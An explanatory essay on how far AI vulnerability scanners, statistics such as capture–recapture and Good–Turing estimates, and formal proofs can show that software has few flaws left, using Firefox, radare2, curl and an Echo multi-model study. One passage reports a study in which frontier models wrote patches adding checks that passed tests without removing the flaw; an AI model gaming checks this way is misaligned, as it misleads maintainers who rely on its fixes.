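In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mythos Preview then found 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, released that April. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* notes that this was more than ten times the older model's total. In Backlist's *Anthropic CFO Krishna Rao on Mythos* (2026), Rao appears to make the same comparison, saying that one model found 22 flaws in an open-source codebase and Mythos then found 250.

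The older model, Opus 4.6, missed many flaws, but fewer than the jump from 22 to 271 suggests. Mozilla's engineers fixed the flaws that Anthropic had sent them in February, then built their own harness and first ran it with Opus 4.6. They found many more vulnerabilities, including some that required reasoning about several parts of the browser running at once. The 22 flaws were what one team found with Opus 4.6, and some of the increase to 271 came from a better harness and a bigger effort.

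Of the 271 flaws, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that normal browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. A single high-severity flaw may not be enough to take over the browser, because an attacker usually has to get through more than one of Firefox's layers of defence.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found the other 111 itself, split roughly equally between Mythos Preview, other AI models, and other techniques such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore accounts for about 308 of the 423, or 73%. The 423 include only flaws that somebody found, so 73% is not the model's recall. The model also didn't necessarily miss the other 115, because someone else may have reported a flaw before the model reached that file.

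Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). Of these, 108 were high severity, 52 moderate and seven low. In early November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated those flaws high severity and had already begun sending out fixes.

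The 81 flaws and the 167 probably overlap, and together they represent between 167 and 248 different flaws, depending on how much. Bot Mutiny cites a report that Mozilla credited OpenAI in the list of fixes for Firefox 159. OpenAI's researchers had also been reporting flaws before that. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), published on 13 October, credits at least six high-severity flaws to Amy Burnett of OpenAI, most of them in the parts of the browser that run JavaScript and similar code.

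### Which of the later finds were misses?

When it searched Firefox in April, Mythos Preview may have missed roughly 81 or more serious flaws that a newer model found in the autumn, but the totals don't establish that number. A flaw found in November counts as a miss for the April scan only if it was already there in April, in code that the scan covered.

Some of the flaws may be new. Programmers changed Firefox constantly between April and November, and every change, including a repair, can add mistakes. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models write patches for six serious vulnerabilities. The models often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. A later scan that found one of the remaining routes would seem to have found a new flaw. More than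 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's repairs, which should make such failures rarer, but there were hundreds of repairs, so some could still have failed in this way.

Other flaws may be old but lie in parts of Firefox that the April scan never examined. Mozilla's engineers wrote in May that they were aiming their scans largely at particular files and functions. A flaw in a skipped file is just as dangerous to someone relying on a certificate for the whole browser, but a better model would not have found it, because the file was never scanned.

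Changes in how Mozilla releases and counts its fixes complicate the comparison further. Mozilla used to group the memory flaws it found internally, so the official list for Firefox 150 combined 316 bugs into three entries. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate entry for each bug. Anyone who compared the number of entries in April and October would see a huge increase, mostly because of this change in counting. They also say that such counts are an unreliable measure of security because companies don't have to list the flaws they discover themselves.

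The releases also come faster. OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026) describes a new two-week cycle, so each release has less time to collect fixes. If the 167 fixes in Firefox 159 represent two weeks of work, Mozilla made about 12 a day, compared with about 14 a day in April, when it made 423. In 2025, it made less than one a day. The true rates could differ, since a repair may take longer than one cycle, but the drop from 271 to 167 is not evidence that Firefox was running out of flaws.

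How much these explanations matter depends on numbers that Mozilla hasn't published. Mythos Preview found 180 high-severity flaws in Firefox 150, and GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more, for a total of 261. If all 81 were in code that the April scan covered, Mythos Preview found 69% of the total. If only 36 were, it found 83% of 216. Mythos Preview also found some flaws that Mozilla fixed in other releases, and counting those would raise both percentages a little. Counting flaws that neither model found would lower them, possibly by a lot.

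A researcher could narrow this down by checking whether the flaws fixed in October also affect Firefox 115, a version from 2023 that still gets security repairs but hardly any new features. Mozilla updated it on the same day it released Firefox 159. Mozilla's list of fixes for Firefox 158 gives each flaw's reporter, severity and bug number, but not when the faulty code entered the browser. If a flaw also affects Firefox 115, it was almost certainly in the browser during the April scan, which would rule out new code as the explanation. A researcher would still need Mozilla's records to tell whether the scan had covered the right file.

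Even without such a check, many of the 81 were probably there in April. Firefox contains more than 20 years of code, and Mythos Preview found one flaw that was 15 years old and another that was 20. Six or seven months of changes would have to be remarkably buggy to introduce 81 serious flaws.

### An almost clean start and an almost empty scan

A smaller project, radare2, provides a clearer case. It is a free tool for taking programs apart to see how they work, and one person, pancake, maintains most of its million-plus lines of code as a hobby. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that pancake had early access to OpenAI's scanning programme and, early in the year, fixed every bug it found. The code had also been through years of fuzzing and static analysis. In October, pancake signed up for Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects. Two weeks later, 372 reports arrived by email,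 with inputs that reproduced the crashes, and pancake found no false alarms among them.

Before that email, pancake had about as good a reason as any maintainer to think the program was in decent shape, since a leading AI company's tool had searched it and every flaw the tool listed had been fixed. That first scan probably missed most of the 372 flaws. Some may be in code written since, and some reports may share a cause, but one hobbyist is unlikely to have added hundreds of memory errors in a few months.

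A rising count can also mean that a search is unfinished. In an investigation of Microsoft reprinted on Techdirt's *bug hunting* page, ProPublica reports that Mythos Preview found 231 critical or important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April 2026, and more than that in the first half of May. If Microsoft was still working through the code, the bugs found in May could be in parts it had not reached in April.

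curl is the best-known case in the other direction. It is much smaller than Firefox, and people have scanned it heavily, including with AI tools. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* recounts that Mythos found only one flaw in curl, of low severity, and that sceptics have used this to argue that the model is overrated. The article considers the result real but not decisive, because Firefox and the security company Palo Alto Networks reported the opposite pattern.

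The result has at least two explanations. Earlier tools and careful maintenance may have removed most of the flaws that a model like Mythos can find, or the scan may not have been very thorough. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, a commentary on the episode, points out that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, did not run the scan himself, and its author would bet on radically different results if he had. Stenberg, whom the commentary quotes, considers AI tools significantly better than traditional code analysers at finding security flaws.

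Stenberg had concluded in April 2026, from the age of reported flaws and the rate of fixes, that curl was not close to zero flaws. An almost empty scan is compatible with that conclusion, because curl may have had few flaws that this detector finds easily, while people using other methods kept finding more.

### Can a program run out of flaws?

Mozilla's Bobby Holley argues that defects are finite and that defenders can at last find them all. The first claim is surely right for a fixed version of a program and a fixed set of rules, because a finite program can contain only so many mistakes. The number of flaws falls if repairs remove more than programmers add. This can still happen with frequent releases if someone scans every change before users get it.

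The long run of finds in Firefox is compatible with a supply of flaws that will eventually run out. When a team first gets a powerful detector, it should expect to find years of accumulated mistakes, and then more each time the detector improves. Holley's colleagues wrote in May, "We haven’t bottomed on all the latent bugs in Firefox", but they were pleased with the direction.

Saxe objects that searches can stop finding bugs while some remain, so no one can conclude from a lack of new finds that a system has no flaws left. Halvar Flake's murky lake analogy illustrates this. Saxe applies the objection even to easy bugs such as memory errors.

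Besides radare2, other events of 2026 support Saxe on this point. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks that an unreleased model had built against widely used products, including Chrome, Safari and Windows. Companies with large security teams make all three, and people had been searching them for flaws for decades.

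Holley and Saxe could both be right. Firefox might one day have no flaws left, and its developers might have no way of knowing it. It would help to search one unchanged version of a program with a series of increasingly strong and quite different detectors. Holley's optimism would seem much more justified if each found fewer serious flaws than the one before. But if each new detector found another few hundred, as happened with radare2, a clean scan from the latest one would deserve little trust. When a bug gets past a fuzzer, matklad usefully recommends that developers improve the fuzzer until it catches that bug and related ones before they fix the program.

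Defenders can also reduce the harm from flaws they haven't found. Rohlf (2026), in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, writes that fixing even a critical vulnerability gives no information about the ones that remain. That is a little too strong, since one mistake often leads an engineer to others like it, but a fix doesn't show how many flaws are left. Rohlf's team at Anthropic has Claude work out which parts of a program outsiders can reach, and then remove or restrict whatever a particular installation doesn't need. An office that never uses a server's file-sharing feature can switch it off, which makes any flaws in that feature, known or unknown, much harder to attack. Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, quotes Halvar Flake's description of the approach as "the one thing that reliably works" and reports the results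 for 25 open-source projects.

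## Can statistics show how many flaws are left?

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake without catching them all. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. If half of them do, the first catch probably took about half the fish in the lake. Software engineers have borrowed this method, called capture–recapture, and use the flaws they have found to estimate how many they have missed. It looks like a promising answer to Halvar Flake's murky lake.

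### Comparing two lists of flaws

Suppose detector A finds 30 flaws in a program, detector B finds 20, and 10 flaws are on both lists. B found 10 of A's 30, or one-third. If B also found one-third of all the flaws in the program, its 20 finds are one-third of the total, so the program has about 60. The detectors found 40 different flaws between them, which leaves about 20 unfound. In general, if A finds a flaws, B finds b, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

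N ≈ a × b / m.

This works only if A's list is a fair sample of all the flaws, so that B's success rate on the list matches its success rate on the whole program. This condition fails when both detectors miss the same kinds of flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which 30 cause memory errors, and both detectors rely on AddressSanitizer. Each might find exactly those 30. The estimated total is then 30 × 30 / 30 = 30, which implies that no flaws are left, when 70 remain.

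The estimate can be badly wrong even if each detector has some chance of finding every flaw. Suppose a system has 50 easy flaws that each detector finds 80% of the time, and 50 hard ones that each finds 10% of the time. On average, each detector finds 45 flaws, and both find the same 32 or 33, so the estimated total is about 62. Together the detectors have found 57 or 58 different flaws, so the estimate puts the number left at about five, when it is actually more than 42, nearly all of them hard.

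Detectors that specialise in different kinds of flaw cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If detector A is good at finding memory errors and detector B at finding permission mistakes, their lists of 30 and 20 flaws might share only one, and the estimated total would jump to 600. For a certifier, an overestimate is safer than an estimate that almost no flaws remain, which two detectors can produce just because they are similar.

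### Three AI models on the same code

In November 2026 the security company Echo published a study that provides numbers for this kind of estimate. IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026) reproduces Echo's press release. Echo used the same harness to run each of three models, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, on three widely used open-source projects. Together the models raised 446 potential findings. Mitchell's *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (2026) explains that Echo then removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and issues that no attacker could reach. That left 121 distinct potential issues, of which 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

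The three models made 100 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 1 = 143 finds, or about 48 each. The average model therefore missed about 73 of the 121 issues, or 60%, without counting any that all three missed.

To estimate how many issues all three models missed, one can use a formula from the statistician Anne Chao. It needs only f₁, the number of issues that exactly one searcher found, and f₂, the number that exactly two found. Suppose N issues exist and each of three models independently finds any given issue with probability p. Then, on average,

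- f₁ = 3p(1 − p)²N,
- f₂ = 3p²(1 − p)N, and
- the number that nobody found is f₀ = (1 − p)³N.

Squaring f₁ and dividing by 3f₂ cancels every p outside the brackets and leaves (1 − p)³N, which is f₀. Chao's formula for three searchers, usually written (2/3) × f₁² / (2f₂), is the same thing. For Echo's data it gives

121 + (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 288,

so about 167 issues would remain unseen. When some issues are harder to find than others, the formula tends to give too low a figure, so statisticians treat it as a lower bound.

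The data fit the simple model surprisingly well. If f₁ is five times f₂, then p is one-sixth, and about 1.3 of the 288 issues should have been found by all three models, compared with the one that was. A count that small is a weak test, though, and the figure of 167 depends on several doubtful inputs.

The estimate depends on the version of the formula. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives it without the factor of 2/3. Leaving the factor out makes no practical difference over millions of automated tests, but with three searchers it would raise the estimated number of unseen issues to 250.

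False alarms matter more. In *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026), the models rated 55 of the 121 issues as high or critical, and Echo tried to exploit all 55. Of these, 31 kept a high rating, 11 were exploitable but did much less damage than the model had predicted, and 13 couldn't be exploited in the test. Echo didn't test the other 66 issues this way. If the same share of all 121 issues were false alarms as the 13 of 55 that failed, there would be about 29. Models are unlikely to invent the same false alarm independently. If only one model reported each of the 29, f₁ falls to 71, and the estimate of unseen issues falls from 167 to 84. But GLM-5.3 wrote the exploits, so some of the 13 failures may be real flaws that it couldn't exploit.

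Echo's totals also pool three projects. Pooling can make Chao's estimate lower than the sum of the projects' separate estimates, but never higher. For instance, if the 100 single finds were split 60, 30 and 10 across the projects, and the 20 double finds 5, 10 and 5, the separate estimates would add up to 277 unseen issues instead of 167.

The models' searches may also not have been independent. All three used the same harness, so anything it kept out of view was hidden from all of them, which would make the estimate too low. But the models also seem to have searched differently, which would make it too high. For example, only Mythos found a flaw that let an attacker crash a program with 512 bytes of input. Echo's researcher Yuval Saggie told Smith that GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code and that GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for another kind of attack. SRLabs, a security research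 company, saw similar specialisation in a test of four models. Claude was strongest at reasoning about a program's overall design, for example, while GLM-5 was good at tracing how data moves through it.

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since Echo ran each model only once per project and repeated runs of one model often differ. PentesterLab (2026) points out this variation in a test by the security company Aikido, which ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Such variation doesn't undermine Chao's estimate, which works best when searches differ by chance, but it weakens Echo's conclusion that defenders need several models, because several runs of one model might have done as well. Echo also has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since it sells a product that runs several models.

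The figure of 167 is too unreliable to put on a certificate, but by each of these calculations at least dozens of issues remain unseen, and the three models clearly did not find everything in the code. Capture–recapture is much better at showing that a search is incomplete than that it is complete. If the detectors' lists barely overlap, at least one detector must have missed a lot, but if the lists match, the detectors may have found everything or may share the same blind spots.

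### Planting flaws

A tester with only one detector can plant flaws in the program, like the marked fish, and see how many the detector finds. Suppose the tester plants 50, and the detector finds 40 of them (80%) along with 24 genuine flaws. If it also found 80% of the genuine flaws, the program had 24 / 0.8 = 30 genuine flaws, and six are still undetected.

Unlike comparing two detectors, planting flaws can expose a blind spot. A tester who suspects that a detector misses permission mistakes can plant ten of them. If the detector finds none, the tester knows not to rely on it for that kind of flaw. But this works only if someone thinks of the right kind of flaw to plant.

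The estimate of six also requires the planted flaws to be as hard to find as the genuine ones. If the detector finds 80% of planted flaws but only 40% of genuine ones, the 24 genuine flaws it found are out of 60, and 36 are left. The tester would see the same results whether six or 36 were left. Planted flaws may be easier to find because they haven't been through the review and testing that usually remove the obvious genuine ones.

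This method underestimates how many flaws are left if the planted flaws are easier to find than the real ones, which is probably what happened in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The competing systems found more than three-quarters of the planted flaws and 18 real ones. By the same arithmetic, the programs had fewer than 24 real flaws of the kinds the systems were looking for, so fewer than six were left. That is hard to believe of a collection of real-world programs, given how many flaws later models found in software that people had already searched heavily.

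Where the tester plants flaws can also affect the estimate. *Beyond Single Bugs*, a 2025 benchmark, tested older open models on files with different numbers of vulnerabilities. Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws in C files with one flaw each, but only 39% in files with nine. The models tended to stop after finding a few. If a tester crowds planted flaws into a few files while the genuine ones are spread thinly, a detector that stops early will find a smaller share of the planted flaws than of the genuine ones, and the tester will overestimate how many genuine ones remain. Current agents may have largely stopped doing this, but a tester can avoid the problem by spreading the planted flaws out.

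Even if the planted flaws are perfectly realistic, 50 is a small sample. A detector that finds 40 of them could easily have a true success rate anywhere from 67% to 89%, so between three and 12 genuine flaws could be left, rather than exactly six.

### Estimating what the next test would reveal

A certifier may care less about the number of remaining flaws than about the chance that further testing would expose one. Böhme became interested in this question before meeting a company whose fuzzer helped certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, or how large a risk of an undiscovered vulnerability was acceptable. Individual security researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

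Böhme proposed borrowing another method from ecology. Ecologists who collect insects in a rainforest cannot catch every species, but they can estimate the chance that the next insect will belong to a new one. In fuzzing, each test input is like an insect, and each distinct behaviour of the program, such as running a particular line of code, is like a species. If f₁ is the number of behaviours that exactly one test has triggered, and n is the number of tests, then the chance that the next test triggers a new behaviour is about

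f₁ / n.

This is the Good–Turing estimate. The reasoning is simplest when each test triggers one behaviour. Any of the n tests could have come last, and its behaviour would then have been new only if no other test triggered it. That is true of f₁ of the tests, so the chance that the next test triggers a new behaviour should be about f₁/n.

A test that exposes a new kind of error also triggers a new behaviour, so the chance of a new error can't be higher than the chance of a new behaviour. The estimated chance of a new behaviour is therefore a rough ceiling on the residual risk, which in this work means the chance that the next test will expose an undiscovered error. In an example from Böhme's *STADS* (2018), the estimate was seven in a million after 12 hours of fuzzing and eight in ten million after a day. At 1,000 tests per second, eight in ten million still means a new behaviour about every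 21 minutes. Most new behaviours are harmless, but the estimate doesn't distinguish them from the harmful ones.

Later work found that these estimates can be seriously wrong, either too high or too low. Blackbox fuzzers choose inputs without learning from earlier results. Most modern fuzzers are greybox fuzzers, which keep inputs that reached new code and build on them, so their chance of finding a given error rises over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in greybox fuzzing. An engineer who trusts them may stop too early, when reaching an acceptable level of risk would take a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

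For blackbox fuzzing, Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that the Good–Turing estimate is usually too high. In their example, a program has a rarely used branch about 1,000 steps long. After 99 tests, only four steps have run exactly once, so the estimate is 4/99, or about 0.04. The hundredth test enters the long branch and raises the number of such steps to 1,021, so the estimate jumps to 1,021/100, or 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that ran at least one of these steps. Three of the 100 did, so their estimate is 0.03.

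On eight real programs, their method's typical error in predicting new behaviours was about one-fifth of the older method's. Predicting bugs was much harder. On four programs with known bugs, the new estimate was still dozens to hundreds of times higher than the actual risk. In greybox fuzzing, one existing estimator was at least 100 times too low on every program they tested, while a version of their own estimator was about 33 times too high on average. For certification, the overestimate is far better because it leads only to wasted testing.

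Estimates of the total number of reachable behaviours have weaker support, because nobody knows the true number for a large program to check them against. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose generating artificial programs for which the true number is known. For real programs, they propose grouping the same tests into 15-minute and then 60-minute blocks, because a reliable estimate shouldn't depend on the size of the blocks. In a follow-up plan, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) note that earlier evaluations found these estimates to be systematically too low. Both papers are plans published before the experiments were run.

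The Good–Turing estimate could also apply to AI detectors if each complete scan counts as one test. Suppose 100 independent scans of the same code find 12 flaws that appear in only one scan each. The next scan should then find about 12/100 = 0.12 new flaws, or roughly one new flaw every eight scans. A team could reasonably use this rate to decide when to stop scanning. Each scan would have to start without the earlier results, because an agent that can read them will search differently.

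However, a low estimate would apply only to flaws that this detector can find. Böhme makes the same point about fuzzers. If a flaw in a phone app appears only when the battery is low, a fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never trigger it, however long it runs. The estimate also leaves out any attack that the bug oracle can't recognise.

### Learning from a long run without failures

Sometimes a test campaign produces no failures at all. Suppose each test independently has the same probability p of failing. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

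(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, n tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the program would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. For example, 3,000 tests without a failure support the claim that a program fails less than once in 1,000 uses, provided that the tests resemble real use and someone would have noticed a failure.

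The rule works well for modest claims, but very strong claims require an impractical amount of testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would average about 10¹⁰ hours between failures, so testers running one copy would expect to wait about 1.1 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system met the target would take about three times as much testing, with no failures.

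Researchers can estimate how many repairs a program needs by extrapolating from its falling failure rate as bugs are fixed, but finding all those bugs can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years because it would cause failures so rarely.

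Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each repair improves the program less than the one before, and the next bug takes longer to find. In tests of a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

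Repairs can also introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only apparent way to become confident in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Firefox releases a new version every two weeks, so most versions will never build up that much failure-free use.

Engineers have also hoped to multiply small probabilities. If three detectors each miss 10% of flaws and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of flaws will escape all three. Butler and Finelli examined the same idea for aircraft that run several separately written versions of a program and choose an output by vote. They concluded that nobody could justify assuming that the versions fail independently at the level flight safety requires. Programmers who work separately can still make the same mistake in a difficult part of a program, and AI models with similar training may miss the same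 flaws.

Littlewood and Strigini think statistical testing can still often measure modest levels of reliability accurately, and the same arithmetic applies to miles driven by autonomous cars. But they stress that a reliability figure holds only for a particular pattern of use. Test inputs have to be statistically representative of the inputs the program will get in service, and the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another.

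### Attackers choose their inputs

This dependence on the pattern of use is the main objection to using any of these figures for security. A failure rate describes inputs that arrive more or less by chance, but an attacker looks for the input that causes the failure and sends it as often as necessary. In the earlier example of a function that fails on one 64-bit value, a billion random tests without a failure would correctly show that fewer than about three random inputs in a billion cause a failure, but an attacker who finds the bad value by reading the code will succeed on the first try.

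A fault that ordinary users would trigger once in 5,000 years therefore barely affects reliability, but an attacker can still use it to break in. Recent vulnerability records support this. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found in a decade of public records that reports of severe bugs that had survived for ten years or more in widely used code had become several times more frequent, so years of ordinary use had been poor evidence that those bugs weren't there.

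The objection applies most strongly to the rule of three and to fuzzing with random inputs. It applies less to capture–recapture with AI detectors, because those detectors also search for damaging inputs. But the resulting estimate covers the flaws that similar searchers would find, and attackers may search differently.

The best reply is that attackers have limited budgets and tools too. They can't try everything, and a flaw that nobody finds does no harm. According to Böhme, the Good–Turing estimate describes the risk from an attacker whose resources are no greater than the tester's and whose fuzzer is no more efficient. A certification body could set a limit on that risk and state the conditions under which the estimate holds. A company that has spent $1 million searching its code with the best model available can reasonably expect a criminal with $1,000 and a weaker model to struggle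 to find a flaw.

This reply is correct but incomplete, because a weaker attacker with a smaller budget may still find flaws that the defender missed. In Echo's study, GLM-5.3 cost about $22 to run and Mythos about $303, yet GLM-5.3 found validated issues that Mythos had missed.

The number of attackers also matters. Suppose six flaws remain in a popular program, and each attacker has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding any given flaw. A single attacker has about a 0.6% chance of finding at least one. If 500 attackers search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. A certificate based on the risk from one attacker would understate the risk to a program that hundreds of people are trying to break.

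Attackers' tools also improve after the certifier has finished. According to Anthropic research cited in Echo's press release, GLM-5.3 was close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. When Mozilla used Mythos Preview to search Firefox in the spring of 2026, Anthropic was still restricting access to the model. By November, anyone could download GLM-5.3. If an estimate made that spring assumed that attackers had nothing as good as Mythos Preview, it would have been out of date within about seven months, even if nobody had changed the code.

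## Can a mathematical proof guarantee what a scan cannot?

An attacker needs only one bad input. A statistical estimate can't rule out that one exists, but a mathematical proof can, because it covers every input without trying any of them. In formal verification, engineers state exactly what a program must do, prove that it does so, and have a second program check the proof. For decades this was too expensive for nearly all software. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced that Claude had written proofs about parts of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use.

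### What no algorithm can decide

Rice's theorem, mentioned earlier as an obstacle to perfect detectors, also limits how far anyone can automate proof. It concerns what a program does when it runs, not how its text looks. If some programs have a given behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every possible program whether the program has that property.

The reason is that such an algorithm could also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a tool could always determine whether a program ever writes outside its own memory. Someone who wants to know whether a program P stops could build a new program Q that works in two steps:

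1. Q runs P inside a simulator, so that nothing P does can damage Q's memory.
2. If P stops, Q writes outside its own memory.

Q has the flaw exactly when P stops, so we could use the tool's answer about Q to determine whether P stops. The same method would work for every P.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem. In a modern version of the argument, suppose a program H could solve it. A programmer could then write a program K that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. K runs forever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it would run forever. When K receives its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts, so H is wrong about K.

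Strictly, Rice's theorem covers only which outputs a program produces for which inputs. The construction of Q extends the argument to memory errors, and replacing Q's bad write with a line that publishes a password extends it to leaks. An AI model running on a computer is also an algorithm, so the limit applies even to a superintelligent detector.

But the theorem assumes unlimited memory, and a real computer has only finitely many states. The number is still enormous, since a machine with just one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with nearly 2,500 digits. More importantly, the theorem rules out only a method that is right about every program. People can still prove things about a particular program, especially if its programmers wrote it to be easy to reason about.

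### Analyses that can answer "don't know"

An algorithm can also avoid the conflict with Rice's theorem by sometimes giving no definite answer. A sound analysis gives a warning whenever it can't prove that a program is free of the kind of flaw it checks for.

One common method works out the range of values that each variable could hold. Suppose a program divides a positive number by 10 and uses the remainder to pick an item from a ten-item list, numbered from zero. The remainder is always between 0 and 9, so the read is safe. Now suppose a program squares a number, divides by 4, and uses the remainder to pick from a two-item list. This is safe too, because square numbers always leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4. But an analyser that tracks only ranges can tell only that the remainder is between 0 and 3, so it warns about a flaw that isn't there.

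An analyser that warned about every program would be sound but useless, so designers have to keep false alarms few enough for people to handle.

Programmers already rely on checks of this sort. The Linux kernel lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the most privileged part of the machine. A verifier checks each program before it runs and rejects any it can't show to be safe. The Rust compiler similarly rejects ordinary code unless it can establish that the code uses memory correctly.

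These checkers are also programs, and they have flaws. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, reports that Anthropic asked Claude to prove that Rust's safe code is safe, and that Claude instead found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory after freeing it. The compiler had accepted such code for more than seven years. Claude also found more than 100 flaws in the eBPF verifier. A sound method can still give wrong answers if programmers implement it badly.

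### Proving a few lines of code

Formal verification can establish more than an automatic analyser can, because a person or an AI model supplies the reasoning. Consider this function in the language C, which looks up an entry in a table of ten numbers:

```
int lookup(int i) {
    if (i < 10)
        return table[i];
    return -1;
}
```

The entries have positions 0 to 9, and the test `i < 10` is there to stop anyone from reading past the end.

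The first step is to write a specification. A simple one would be that for every value of i, the function reads no memory outside the table.

The next part is a model of the machine, which defines what the code does. In it, i is a whole number between about -2 billion and 2 billion. Each entry takes four bytes, so the table is 40 bytes long, and entry i occupies bytes 4i to 4i + 3, counting from the start of the table.

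The proof then has two cases. If i is 10 or more, the function returns −1 without reading the table. If i is less than 10, the function reads bytes 4i to 4i + 3, and the proof has to show that these lie between 0 and 39. The upper limit holds because i is at most 9 and 4 × 9 + 3 = 39. The lower limit holds only if i is at least 0, and nothing in the code guarantees that. The proof therefore cannot be completed, and the missing step reveals a flaw. If i is −1, the function reads the four bytes just before the table.

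Changing the test to `i >= 0 && i < 10` repairs the function. In the second case `i` now lies between 0 and 9, so both limits hold and the proof is complete. It covers more than four billion possible inputs in a few lines. The proof would be the same length if `i` were a 64-bit number, which has too many possible values for anyone to test them all.

Suppose a program uses a loop to add up the entries of a table of unknown length. Nobody can write out a separate case for every length, so the prover looks for an invariant, a statement that is true before the first round of the loop and stays true after each round. Here the invariant could be that the program's position in the table never exceeds the table's length. If each round preserves the invariant, it holds after any number of rounds.

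The last step is to check the proof, since people and AI models both make mistakes in long arguments. Engineers write the proof in a formal language such as Rocq, Lean or Isabelle, where every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A fairly small program called the kernel then checks each step. Checking takes no ingenuity, so the kernel can be much simpler than the person or AI model that found the proof.

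### Why an AI can write the proof but not approve the specification

The kernel checks every proof, so a proof can be used even if its author is unreliable. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because hallucinations do no harm, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Someone who trusts the checker, the machine model and the specification doesn't need to trust Claude or read its proof.

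The specification has no such safeguard. A version of `lookup` that always returned −1 would never read outside the table, so it would meet the specification. So would a version with the typo `i < 9`, which never returns the last entry. A stronger specification would require the function to return the right entry whenever i is between 0 and 9. But the kernel can't determine which specification the programmer wanted.

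AI models can write bad specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a model that had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding two to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. The model's translation required x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A security specification can go wrong in the same way. If it covers only inputs that are both longer than ten bytes and shorter than five, every program meets it, because no such input exists.

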